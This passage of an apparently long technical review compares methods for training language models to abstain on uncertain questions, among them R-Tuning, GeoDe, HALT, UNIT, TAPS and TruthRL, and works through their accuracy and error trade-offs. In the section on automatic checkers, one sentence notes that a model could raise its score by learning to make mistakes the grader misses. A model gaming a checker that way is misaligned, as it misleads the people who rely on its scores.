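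If training only turns answers into refusals, the reliability scores can also be used to roughly estimate how many TriviaQA questions each model answered right and wrong. With Llama3-8B, GeoDe gave about four more right answers per 100 questions than R-Tuning and one more wrong one. With Qwen3-8B, it gave about the same number of right answers and two fewer wrong ones. CRaFT mostly reduced wrong answers by giving fewer right ones too, while GeoDe seems to have chosen its refusals better on these questions.

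The advantage is less clear when the prompt includes documents. An and colleagues tested the models with a passage that contained the answer, and again with a distracting passage added. Here they report right and wrong answers directly, as percentages:

| Method | Answer passage: right / wrong | With distracting passage: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 71.2 / 28.8 | 63.8 / 36.2 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 / 11.8 | 50.4 / 15.3 |
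| Question probe, no filter | 67.3 / 13.0 | 63.3 / 16.8 |
| Question probe, GeoDe | 51.5 / 9.2 | 49.1 / 11.4 |
| Answer probe, no filter | 54.8 / 11.9 | 50.0 / 15.7 |
| Answer probe, GeoDe | 55.8 / 9.2 | 53.4 / 13.0 |

With the answer probe, the distance filter gave more right answers and fewer errors. With the question probe, when the prompt had only the answer passage, the filter avoided 3.8 errors per 100 questions but lost 15.8 right answers. The reliability score still rose from 61.0 to 61.8, although the trade is worthwhile only if an error offsets more than about four right answers. The unfiltered question probe is the best method in both settings unless an error offsets at least 2.6 right answers.

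### Are the questions near the boundary noise?

An and colleagues argue that questions near the boundary have noisy labels, which make it harder for the model to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. As evidence, they sort questions into ten groups by distance from the boundary. In the nearest group, the probe ranked a known question above an unknown one less than 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But even a perfect probe should do badly there, because if the model really has about a 50% chance of answering each of these questions correctly, no classifier can reliably predict which ones it will get right.

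A better test held the number of training questions fixed. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary gave a reliability of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. The order was the same on Natural Questions. So distant questions are more useful for refusal training, but the nearest ones still worked about as well as randomly chosen questions with the probe's labels, which scored 73.3. This may be because GeoDe labels a question by its side of the boundary, not by whether the model answered it correctly. Even close to the boundary, questions with similar hidden states usually get the same label.

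Keeping fewer questions eventually lowers reliability. On TriviaQA, it was 75.6 when An and colleagues kept half of the questions, 73.4 when they kept 12.5%, and 68.1 when they kept 6.25%. They attribute the decline to insufficient data. But 6.25% is nearly 5,000 questions, the same size as CRaFT's training set for MMLU, so the remaining examples may also have been too extreme for the model to learn where to stop answering.

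R-Tuning-01, a simpler filter, achieves part of GeoDe's gain without a probe. It samples ten answers per question and keeps only questions for which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, between R-Tuning's 75.0 and GeoDe's 77.6, and 60.0 on Natural Questions, between 58.7 and 61.6. Those GeoDe scores are for the version that reads the question. The version that reads the answer did no better than R-Tuning-01, scoring 75.6 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, although An and colleagues call R-Tuning-01 inferior to GeoDe.

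By the same rough estimate as before, R-Tuning-01 gave about 2.5 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 TriviaQA questions than R-Tuning. R-Tuning-01 may therefore have gained mostly by refusing more, while GeoDe kept the right answers. GeoDe also takes less compute, because it needs only one answer to each of the probe's 10,000 training questions, and the version that reads the question can label the rest without generating any answers.

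### The case for keeping partly known questions

Gekhman and colleagues found that partly known questions were the most useful to train on, but their main experiments taught models to answer every question. Their finding seems to contradict the results for GeoDe, but an example can help a model practise recalling facts and still be a poor guide to which questions it should refuse.

The recall benefit also extends to new subjects. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on facts about locations and tested it on 14 other topics. On facts that the original model had got right at most a quarter of the time, accuracy was 25.0% after training on partly known facts and 17.7% after training on the best-known facts. CRaFT and GeoDe take their answer examples from the surest questions, so they may give up some of this benefit. Neither method's tests measure the loss, because there is no way to tell from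 a refusal whether the model could still have answered the question.

Discarding questions of intermediate confidence had mixed results in an earlier method. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, measured confidence by the probability of the least likely token in the model's answer. They trained the model to answer above one threshold and refuse below a lower one, and discarded the questions in between. They trained a comparison model on all the questions, with refusals for those it had answered wrongly.

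With Llama 2 Chat 7B, leaving out questions near the boundary led to about two fewer right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 TriviaQA questions. The results were better on PopQA, which neither model had trained on, with about 1.8 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones per 100. On Natural Questions, there were 1.7 more right answers but 2.8 more wrong ones. The method also used different labels and an additional training loss, so leaving out these questions may not explain the differences.

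How a developer labels a question may matter more than whether it stays in the training set. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified the training examples that should most affect whether a model abstains, then changed 2.5% of the training data in different ways. Deleting examples had weak and inconsistent effects across four models, while replacing the responses to the same examples with refusals consistently increased abstention. The tests used unanswerable questions, and GeoDe removes far more of the data, so the results are only indirect evidence about partly known questions.

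### When the model meets a question it never trained on

A model trained without partly known questions still has to answer or refuse them once it is deployed, and these are the questions where the right choice depends on how bad an error would be.

R-Tuning-01 drops questions near the boundary, so it produces the same training set whether a user counts an error as cancelling one right answer or nine. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, it would keep about 267 known and 267 unknown questions, nearly all with an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1, and drop the other 467. The questions it keeps do little to determine the trained model's cut-off, although the cut-off greatly affects the score. When an error cancels nine right answers, the score ranges from −1,750 with a cut-off of 0.1 to 250 with a cut-off of 1.0.

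The mix of examples gives the developer some control over the cut-off. An and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with different shares of known examples, and both right and wrong answers became more common as that share rose, which fits the second term of the cut-off formula. A developer could adjust the mix until the model gave an acceptable balance of right and wrong answers, but would need partly known questions in the validation set to measure that balance.

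The change from answering to refusing is likely to be gradual, as Kang and colleagues found when they trained a model to refuse unfamiliar questions. They also trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.6, so the reward favors either answering or refusing a partly known question without anyone having to label it.

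Near the boundary, small changes to the prompt can also reverse the decision. An and colleagues describe a test in which Qwen3-8B had to say where the Latin language originated. From the question alone, the probe gave a 60.5% chance that the model knew the answer. This fell to 45.6% when a passage containing the right answer, "Italic languages", was added. With a distracting passage instead, it rose to 72.1%, and the model answered "River Tiber".

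## HALT, a threshold for each part of a long answer

The methods so far put one label on each question, which works poorly when the answer contains many facts. If a biography has ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it will be entirely correct only about 35% of the time. A strict label would therefore teach the model to refuse to write the biography even though it gets most of the facts right. A lenient label would teach it to state everything, including the errors.

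*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) labels the parts of an answer instead. Becker and colleagues' filter, described earlier, also does this, but for training responses that someone else wrote. HALT starts from the model's own responses and lets the developer choose how cautious the trained model should be.

### From five responses to one target

1. Show the base model four solved examples and a new prompt, and sample five responses.
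2. Split each response into fragments. For biographies, a model trained to extract facts produces separate statements. For mathematics, Llama 3 405B splits the solution at natural breaks. Medical answers split into sentences and programs into lines.
3. Have Llama 3 405B check the fragments against the person's Wikipedia article or the reference solution.
4. Rank the five responses by their share of correct fragments and pick one, using a setting called $\alpha$.
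5. Take the errors out of that response and use the rest as the training target.

The last step depends on the subject. Statements in a biography don't depend on one another, so HALT deletes only the wrong ones. In mathematics, medicine and coding, each fragment is assumed to build on the ones before it, so HALT replaces the first wrong fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here". A biography with no correct statements also becomes "Unsure from here".

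The setting $\alpha$ only determines which response goes through this process. HALT ranks the $N$ responses from worst to best and takes number $\lceil \alpha N \rceil$. Here are the training targets that Franzmeyer and colleagues print for two prompts. One asks about Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, and the other asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5.

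| $\alpha$ | Daniel the Stylite | Triangle problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Died on 11 December 493 | The triangle's area is 20. Unsure from here. |
| 0.6 | Born around 409; died on 11 December 493; was a Christian saint | The triangle's area is 20 and the rectangle's is 40. Unsure from here. |
| 0.8 | The same three facts, plus his commemoration on 11 December in the Eastern Orthodox Church | The areas are 20 and 40, so the fraction is 1/2. |

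The strictest biography omits the statement that Daniel was a saint, but the remaining sentence calls him "Saint Daniel". Uncertainty can therefore hardly explain the omission, which probably reflects which response HALT picked.

In the triangle example, the two stricter targets contain only correct steps but never answer the question. They are no more useful than a plain refusal to someone who wanted the fraction, yet they earn partial credit on a measure that counts correct steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all fragments as equally valuable.

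### What the setting means as a threshold

For step-by-step answers, $\alpha$ works like a threshold on sampled accuracy. If the five responses have the same number of steps, the second-worst is right up to a given step only if at least four of the five are. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 4/5, 3/5 or 2/5. By the earlier formula, one wrong step then cancels 4, 1.5 or 0.67 right ones.

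The paper is inconsistent about which responses it used. The formula gives the second-, third- and fourth-worst, but the description of the experiments lists the three best, because training on the two worst could leave a model with almost no correct output. If the three best were used, the thresholds would be 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and even the strictest setting would be fairly lenient.

A threshold has a stronger effect when steps depend on each other, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of being right when the previous ones are, the chance that the solution is still right after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$. A model with a threshold of 0.8 should stop after two steps, one with 0.6 after four, and one with 0.4 after eight. The same model could therefore finish a four-step problem with a threshold of 0.6 but stop halfway with 0.8.

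In biographies, HALT judges each fact by its one appearance in the chosen response, much as R-Tuning judged a question by one answer, so $\alpha$ doesn't set a threshold for each fact. A birth date that is right in that response stays in the target even if the other four responses got it wrong. Becker and colleagues test each claim with ten answers, which is closer to a true threshold for each fact.

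### Completeness against correctness

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on each of the four subjects at each of the three settings. They measured two things:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{n_{\text{given}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{n_{\text{desired}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{desired}}$ is the number of fragments a full answer needs. Correctness is one minus the risk, measured over fragments. Completeness falls when the model abstains or is wrong.

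HALT raised correctness by 15% on average. The paper plots the results for each setting but doesn't print the values. It reports only that changing $\alpha$ moved correctness by ±17% for Llama 3 70B and ±12% for Llama 3 8B. These are presumably percentage points, since the paper also describes a rise from 51% to 87% as 36%. Without the matching figures for completeness, readers can't tell how many correct fragments each stricter setting lost for each error it avoided.

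That calculation is possible for one model, a Llama 3 70B that the researchers trained on all four subjects together at $\alpha = 0.4$. Its correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, and it kept 53% of the standard model's completeness. In absolute terms, its completeness was only 25%, which puts the standard model's at about 47%. For every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the outcomes were roughly:

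| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 47 | 45 |
| HALT | 25 | 4 |

HALT lost about 22 right fragments and avoided about 42 wrong ones, or 1.9 errors avoided for each right fragment lost. It is the better model if a wrong fragment does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong fragment does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a right one does good, giving no answer would be better still. These figures are averages over four very different subjects, so the ratio of errors avoided to right fragments lost could be quite different in any one of them.

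### Why the combined score barely moves

The paper's summary measure is F1, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,n_{\text{correct}}}{n_{\text{given}} + n_{\text{desired}}}$$

Adding a fragment raises F1 if the fragment's chance of being right is above $F_1/2$. At an F1 of 0.68, the implied threshold is 0.34, so a wrong fragment lowers F1 only about half as much as a right one raises it. The threshold can never exceed 0.5, so F1 rewards caution too little for anyone who thinks a wrong fragment does more harm than a right one does good.

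This helps explain why HALT improved F1 by only 4% on average over the baselines. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 70B. In the last column, $n_{\text{desired}}$ is the number of correct fragments the base model produced when prompted with examples, so a model can score 1 without knowing everything.

| Subject | F1 against a full answer: standard / HALT | F1 against the base model's ability: standard / HALT |
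|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.87 |
| Medicine | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Coding | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.83 |

HALT helped most with biographies, where only 31% of the base model's statements were correct, and made little difference in medicine, where 84% were. In medicine, a control model trained on responses with their endings cut off to match the length of HALT's scored 0.82 against a full answer, and HALT was no better than this control at choosing what to leave out. HALT did slightly better than the control in mathematics and coding, where the control scored 0.64 and 0.38 respectively.

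Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained the models to refuse whole questions, using Cheng and colleagues' method, and the results support labelling fragments instead. With Gemma 2 9B, whole-question refusal had an F1 of 0.13 in mathematics and 0.02 in coding, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for HALT. In coding, the model presumably got so few programs entirely right that nearly all of its training targets under Cheng and colleagues' method were refusals.

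HALT needs a separately trained model for each setting. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) avoids this by putting the requested level of factuality in the prompt, as Idk-HIR did for short answers. Its training responses leave out only as much low-confidence content as each level requires. At the strictest level, where every fact must be verified, only 23.6% of the trained model's outputs met the requirement, though none of the baselines' outputs did.

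### Cutting uncertain claims or listing them

Deleting a doubtful claim removes it even for readers who would have been willing to check it. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares deleting uncertain claims with warning readers about them. Both versions of its method, UNIT, start from human-written training responses. In the paper's example, a response about Paris says that the city is the capital of France, has the Eiffel Tower and is home to 2 million people. If the model is unsure of the population, UNIT-cut removes that claim and has GPT-4o rewrite the rest. UNIT-ref keeps the response unchanged and adds a "reflection" at the end that lists the population as uncertain.

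UNIT doesn't sample answers or check claims against a reference. For each token in a claim, it looks at the alternatives the model finds likely and uses a second model to sort them by meaning. If $P_{\text{same}}$ is the probability of alternatives that keep the meaning and $P_{\text{contra}}$ the probability of those that contradict it, the claim's uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \prod_{x \,\in\, \text{claim}} \frac{P_{\text{same}}(x)}{P_{\text{same}}(x) + P_{\text{contra}}(x)}$$

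The highest-scoring quarter of claims in the training data counts as uncertain, so the cut-off, like R-Tuning-U's, has no fixed relation to accuracy.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on LFRQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with long answers. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system judged true. Informativeness is how often GPT-4o preferred the response over a reference model's, with ties counting half and accuracy ignored. For UNIT-ref, both scores leave out the reflection.

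| Training data | Biographies: truthfulness / informativeness | WildHalu: truthfulness / informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 50.2 / 15.6 | 73.8 / 18.8 |
| UNIT-cut | 70.5 / 10.0 | 88.9 / 10.5 |

| Training data | Biographies: truthfulness / informativeness | WildHalu: truthfulness / informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 50.2 / 15.6 | 73.8 / 22.0 |
| UNIT-ref | 49.8 / 15.8 | 78.4 / 21.0 |

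The two methods' scores on WildHalu aren't directly comparable because the original model's informativeness differs between the two comparisons. UNIT-cut raised truthfulness in every comparison across the training mixtures. It always made Llama less informative, but it made Qwen 2.5 14B more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons. Informativeness is a preference rate, not a count of claims, so these results don't show how many correct claims are lost.

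Listing the doubtful claims keeps every correct claim in the answer, and the reader can check a doubtful date before using it or ignore a doubtful detail that doesn't matter. But UNIT-ref still trains the model to state facts it may not know, and across all the mixtures its answers showed no statistically significant gain in truthfulness. The benefit therefore depends on whether the warnings mark the claims that are likely to be wrong.

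The warnings were only slightly better than chance. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it didn't, which gives 50% for random warnings. The Llama model in the table scored 54.2% on biographies and 51.2% on WildHalu. If an answer had 100 claims, half of them false, and the model listed 25, a score of 54% would mean that about 14 or 15 of the listed claims were false, compared with 12 or 13 if the model had picked them at random. The other 75 claims would still include about 35 false ones.

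Most of the weakness seems to lie in the uncertainty score. Wu and colleagues found that, on biographies, the model reached 69% at listing the claims that the score marked as uncertain. By the same measure, the score itself reached only 64% at separating true claims from false ones, even with the best possible cut-off.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried something similar with Llama 3 70B, training it to mark the first wrong step and all later ones as uncertain instead of dropping them. Leaving out the marked fragments improved correctness about as much as ordinary HALT did, and including them kept responses about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. They labeled fragments by checking for errors rather than by measuring uncertainty, which may be why their warnings were more useful. They didn't test this on biographies, where a model could add uncertain statements indefinitely.

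A model can also make a doubtful claim less specific, so that the reader loses some detail but not the whole fact. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies this option. For Daniel the Stylite, the model might write "died in the late fifth century" instead of giving the day.

### Dependent steps and unreliable checkers

In a long answer, one error can cause another, which rarely happens in a short one. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find $a = 2 + 2$ and then $b = a + 1$. If it writes $a = 3$ and then $b = 4$, the second step follows from the first, so the model may be quite certain of $b = 4$ even though it is wrong. For this reason, they restrict UNIT to requests for information.

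In this case, HALT treats everything after the first error as wrong. This suits a calculation better than a program, where a mistake in one line may not affect later lines. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest mapping which fragments depend on which, but leave that to future work.

Automatic checking introduces errors. The researchers labelled 300 Llama 3 70B responses per subject by hand and compared their labels with the checker's results. In biographies, the checker misjudged 0.27 of 9.58 statements per response, or about 3%. In mathematics, it misplaced the first error by 0.6 steps in solutions that averaged 5.54 steps. In coding, it was off by 1.14 lines out of 7.85, or about 15%, slightly more than the 13% error rate reported for the combined model. If the same checker grades both the training data and the final tests, a model could also raise its score by learning to make mistakes that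 the checker misses.

A reference text can also be incomplete. HALT's checker must label each biographical statement true or false according to the Wikipedia article, so it may reject a true statement that the article doesn't mention. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) excludes claims that its checker can't verify, because a claim missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. However, this leaves the method untested on the claims that are hardest to check.

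## Choosing the threshold when the model answers

HALT and most of the earlier methods need a separately trained model for each level of caution, because developers build the threshold into the training data. Developers can instead let the model answer every question, give each answer a confidence score, and withhold the answers that score too low. They can then choose the cut-off after training and change it for each use. This alternative is the main challenge to thresholded labels, because the labels may not achieve anything that a later cut-off can't.

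### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows a method's risk at every coverage. Suppose a model answers five questions and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the cut-off one answer at a time gives five operating points:

| Answers shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

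The area under the curve is the average risk across these coverages, and lower is better. Here it is about 0.20. It would be 0.13 if the model had ranked both wrong answers last, and 0.71 if it had ranked them first. A random order gives 0.40 on average, which is the model's overall error rate. Even a perfect order leaves the area above 0 because two answers are still wrong. A model can therefore reduce the area by answering more questions correctly as well as by ranking its answers better.

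As in the earlier example of random refusals, withholding one of the five answers at random doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. On average, wrong answers fall from 40% to 32% of all questions, which lowers the hallucination rate, but the risk stays at 40%. Withholding the least confident answer instead would remove an error, and the risk would fall to 25%.

The area gives every coverage equal weight, while a user with a particular price for errors needs only one point on the curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for finding it. If a right answer earns $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and a refusal earns 0, the average score per question is

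$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, showing two of the five answers scores 0.2, and so does showing four. A higher threshold favours showing two, and a slightly lower one favours showing four.

### Training for accuracy first

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from R-Tuning's) propose a method called TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select":

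1. Train the model with reinforcement learning to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Refusals earn nothing extra, so the model learns to answer every question.
2. Generate one greedy answer to each new question and give it a confidence score.
3. Withhold the answer if the score is below a cut-off, which the developer can change at any time.

They tried four confidence scores. The simplest is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy groups ten more sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. The last score comes from a linear probe like GeoDe's. The probe learns from answers labelled only right or wrong, but its score is graded because it outputs a probability.

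Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, without giving them documents. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, with TruthRL at three rewards for refusing, and with UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for refusing during training. Every method started from the same models and used the same training questions. The researchers counted the questions each trained model answered, then kept the same number of TAPS's most confident answers.

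The table gives the average risk, in percent, over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The middle column shows the results of applying a probe to the starting model, without the accuracy training.

| Trained model | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, refusal reward −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| TruthRL, refusal reward 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
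| TruthRL, refusal reward 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

At equal coverage, a method with lower risk gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better however harmful errors are. For example, with Llama on TriviaQA, R-Tuning and TAPS each answered 74 of every 100 questions. R-Tuning got 65 right and 9 wrong, while TAPS got about 69 right and 4 wrong.

R-Tuning is the only method in the table that trains on thresholded labels, and on average it did worse than its own starting model with a probe attached. The comparison used the padding version of R-Tuning, which still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, and this may have made its answers worse. Zhang and colleagues also counted every "unsure" as a refusal, although a developer could rank R-Tuning's answers by the probability of "sure" and move the cut-off. The comparison is therefore strong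 evidence against R-Tuning as people usually apply it, but weaker evidence against labels in general.

The result against TruthRL is closer. TAPS with the probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk across all 27 was 1.5 points lower on average. On Qwen3-8B, its risk was lower in all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. In the other eighteen, its risk was lower in only eight and was 0.3 points higher on average. The 27 comparisons reuse the same nine TAPS models, so they are weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be.

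How well a threshold works depends heavily on the confidence score. When Zhang and colleagues set thresholds so that the starting models answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, 59% of the answers withheld using average log-probability were wrong. The figure was 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy, about the same as for TruthRL's own refusals. Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially for Llama. The probe remained more reliable because Zhang and colleagues trained a new one on each finished model.

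### What a later cut-off requires

The TAPS probe needs thousands of answers graded against references, much like the labelling recipe. Semantic entropy needs no grading, but the model must generate ten extra answers to every question it receives in use.

Choosing a cut-off for a given penalty for wrong answers also requires graded questions similar to the ones users will ask. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested a cut-off on P(True) after converting the scores into estimated probabilities of being right. When the conversion was based on answers to the test questions themselves, the cut-off clearly beat, at a threshold of 0.5, a prompt that offered the model the reply "I abstain". When the conversion was based on TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, the cut-off did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 0.75. The developer can still move such a cut-off freely, but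 may not know what accuracy a given setting will produce.

A developer can add a later cut-off to a model that already refuses, but this can only make the model more cautious, because a refused question has no answer to recover. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the answers that TruthRL's Qwen3-8B gave. The combination did about as well as TAPS on TriviaQA and sometimes better at low coverage on the other two datasets.

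### Labels from the model's own doubt

If a confidence score can decide what to withhold, it can also decide which training questions get a refusal. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested this with the simplest score, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ are the tokens of the model's greedy answer to question $q$. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is about −0.51, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.6.

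They ranked 700 training questions by this score, replaced the answers to the lowest-scoring ones with "I'm not sure" and kept the model's own answers to the rest. This didn't require checking whether any answer was right. For comparison, they trained a second version on refusals for the questions the model had answered wrongly. They used LoRA for both versions. The 700 test questions, from PopQA and TriviaQA, shared no entities with the training questions.

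The table gives each model's risk. The coverage figures are for the version trained without correctness labels, and the last column compares that version with the original model, which answered every question.

| Model | Original risk | Risk with correctness labels | Risk without them | Coverage | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 3.6 |
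| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 2.1 |

Both trained versions made far fewer errors than the original models. Refusing at random would not have lowered the risk, so the token probabilities contain useful information. For all six models, the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlapped, and Asaria and colleagues report detecting no difference between the versions.

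That result doesn't rule out a sizeable difference. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions, so each risk is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. If the version with correctness labels answered as many, the risks would have to differ by about 24 points before the two intervals stopped overlapping. For Llama 3.1 8B, which answered about 266, they would have to differ by about 9 points. Comparing the two versions question by question would detect smaller differences, because they probably answered many of the same questions. To establish that the methods are equivalent, one would also have to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the true difference is smaller. Asaria and colleagues leave this for future work.

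The methods' coverage also matched only loosely. The versions without correctness labels answered between 8% and 38% of the questions, and the others answered roughly 15% to 50%. A model that answers fewer questions usually has lower risk, so the mismatch favours the method without labels, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge. Each model had only one training run per method, and the intervals don't include variation between runs.

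Another control tested whether the gains came from extra practice on hard questions. It gave the low-scoring questions more weight in training but kept answers as their targets. The resulting model still answered nearly every question and made as many errors as the original, which fits the idea that the refusals produced the gains. But the extra practice had little chance of reducing errors, since practising answers about one set of entities doesn't supply facts about another. Asaria and colleagues also ran this control on only 250 questions, with a simpler grader.

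### Confidently wrong answers

Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favours an answer, not whether the answer is true. In the earlier example of a false belief about the first US president, the method without labels would keep "Lincoln" as the training target and reinforce the mistake.

Asaria and colleagues found that the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly, with a probability too high for the score to flag. This figure must come from a more lenient cut-off than the one in the table, which left at most 7% of questions with wrong answers. A stricter cut-off catches more of these errors but also withholds right answers of similar confidence.

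Correctness labels should have an advantage on questions the model gets confidently wrong, because they mark such errors in the training data. The advantage may be small, because the labels can help the model refuse new questions of this kind only if its internal state differs between confident errors and confident correct answers. This may partly explain why the study found no difference.

The token-probability score also did much better in Asaria and colleagues' tests than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The models Zhang and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, and once a model has arrived at a name in its reasoning, it may write that name with high probability whether or not it is right. Asaria and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their result may not carry over to reasoning models.

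### The case for refusing in the answer

The best argument for training refusals into the model is that it can then abstain without an external scorer. Asaria and colleagues trained them in for this reason, though they could have used their score to filter the original model's answers. The refusal appears in the text that the user reads, and anyone who downloads the model gets this behavior with it. A TAPS model without its scorer answers every question, including those it has little chance of getting right.

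There is also some evidence that trained refusals can beat a confidence cut-off. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained several copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and each copy had a different penalty for errors. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never refused. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and refused to answer 34.4%. Whenever errors had a penalty, these models scored higher than a model that stated its confidence and abstained below a threshold. Stated confidence may be a weaker signal than Zhang and colleagues' probe, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

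A model trained to refuse can also stop refusing when the prompt changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for refusing unanswerable questions. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to answer such questions with "I don't know". When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

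This may be because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. If the model almost never refused without an instruction to do so, training prompts that lacked the instruction produced few refusals to reward. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the refusal as a target, so it may reduce this problem. The test also used unanswerable questions, and a model might behave differently on an ordinary trivia question that it can't answer correctly.

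But supervised refusals can be fragile too. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fine-tuning taught OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt, but the model stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. Across 12 versions of four open models without this training, telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

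A trained refusal therefore depends on something outside the model, a prompt close enough to the ones used in training. This is a smaller requirement than a scorer, but a user or developer can break it without noticing by rewording the prompt. A filter outside the model still applies its cut-off when the wording changes, although the scores may shift.

### Setting the threshold with a reward

Reinforcement learning can set a threshold without sorting the questions first. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and a refusal earns $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when

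$$q > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

where $q$ is the chance of being right. Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL with three values of $r$ on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Reward for refusing | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
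| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 avoided about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it to 0.5 lost 1.7 right answers for each further error avoided. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0, but their main score counts an error as cancelling one right answer, which is the same weighting that a reward of 0 implies. If an error cancels three right answers, the model with a reward of 0.5 is the best of the three. A reward of −0.5 implies that an error cancels a third of a right answer, but even with that weighting, the model with a reward of 0 scores slightly higher than the model with a reward of −0.5.

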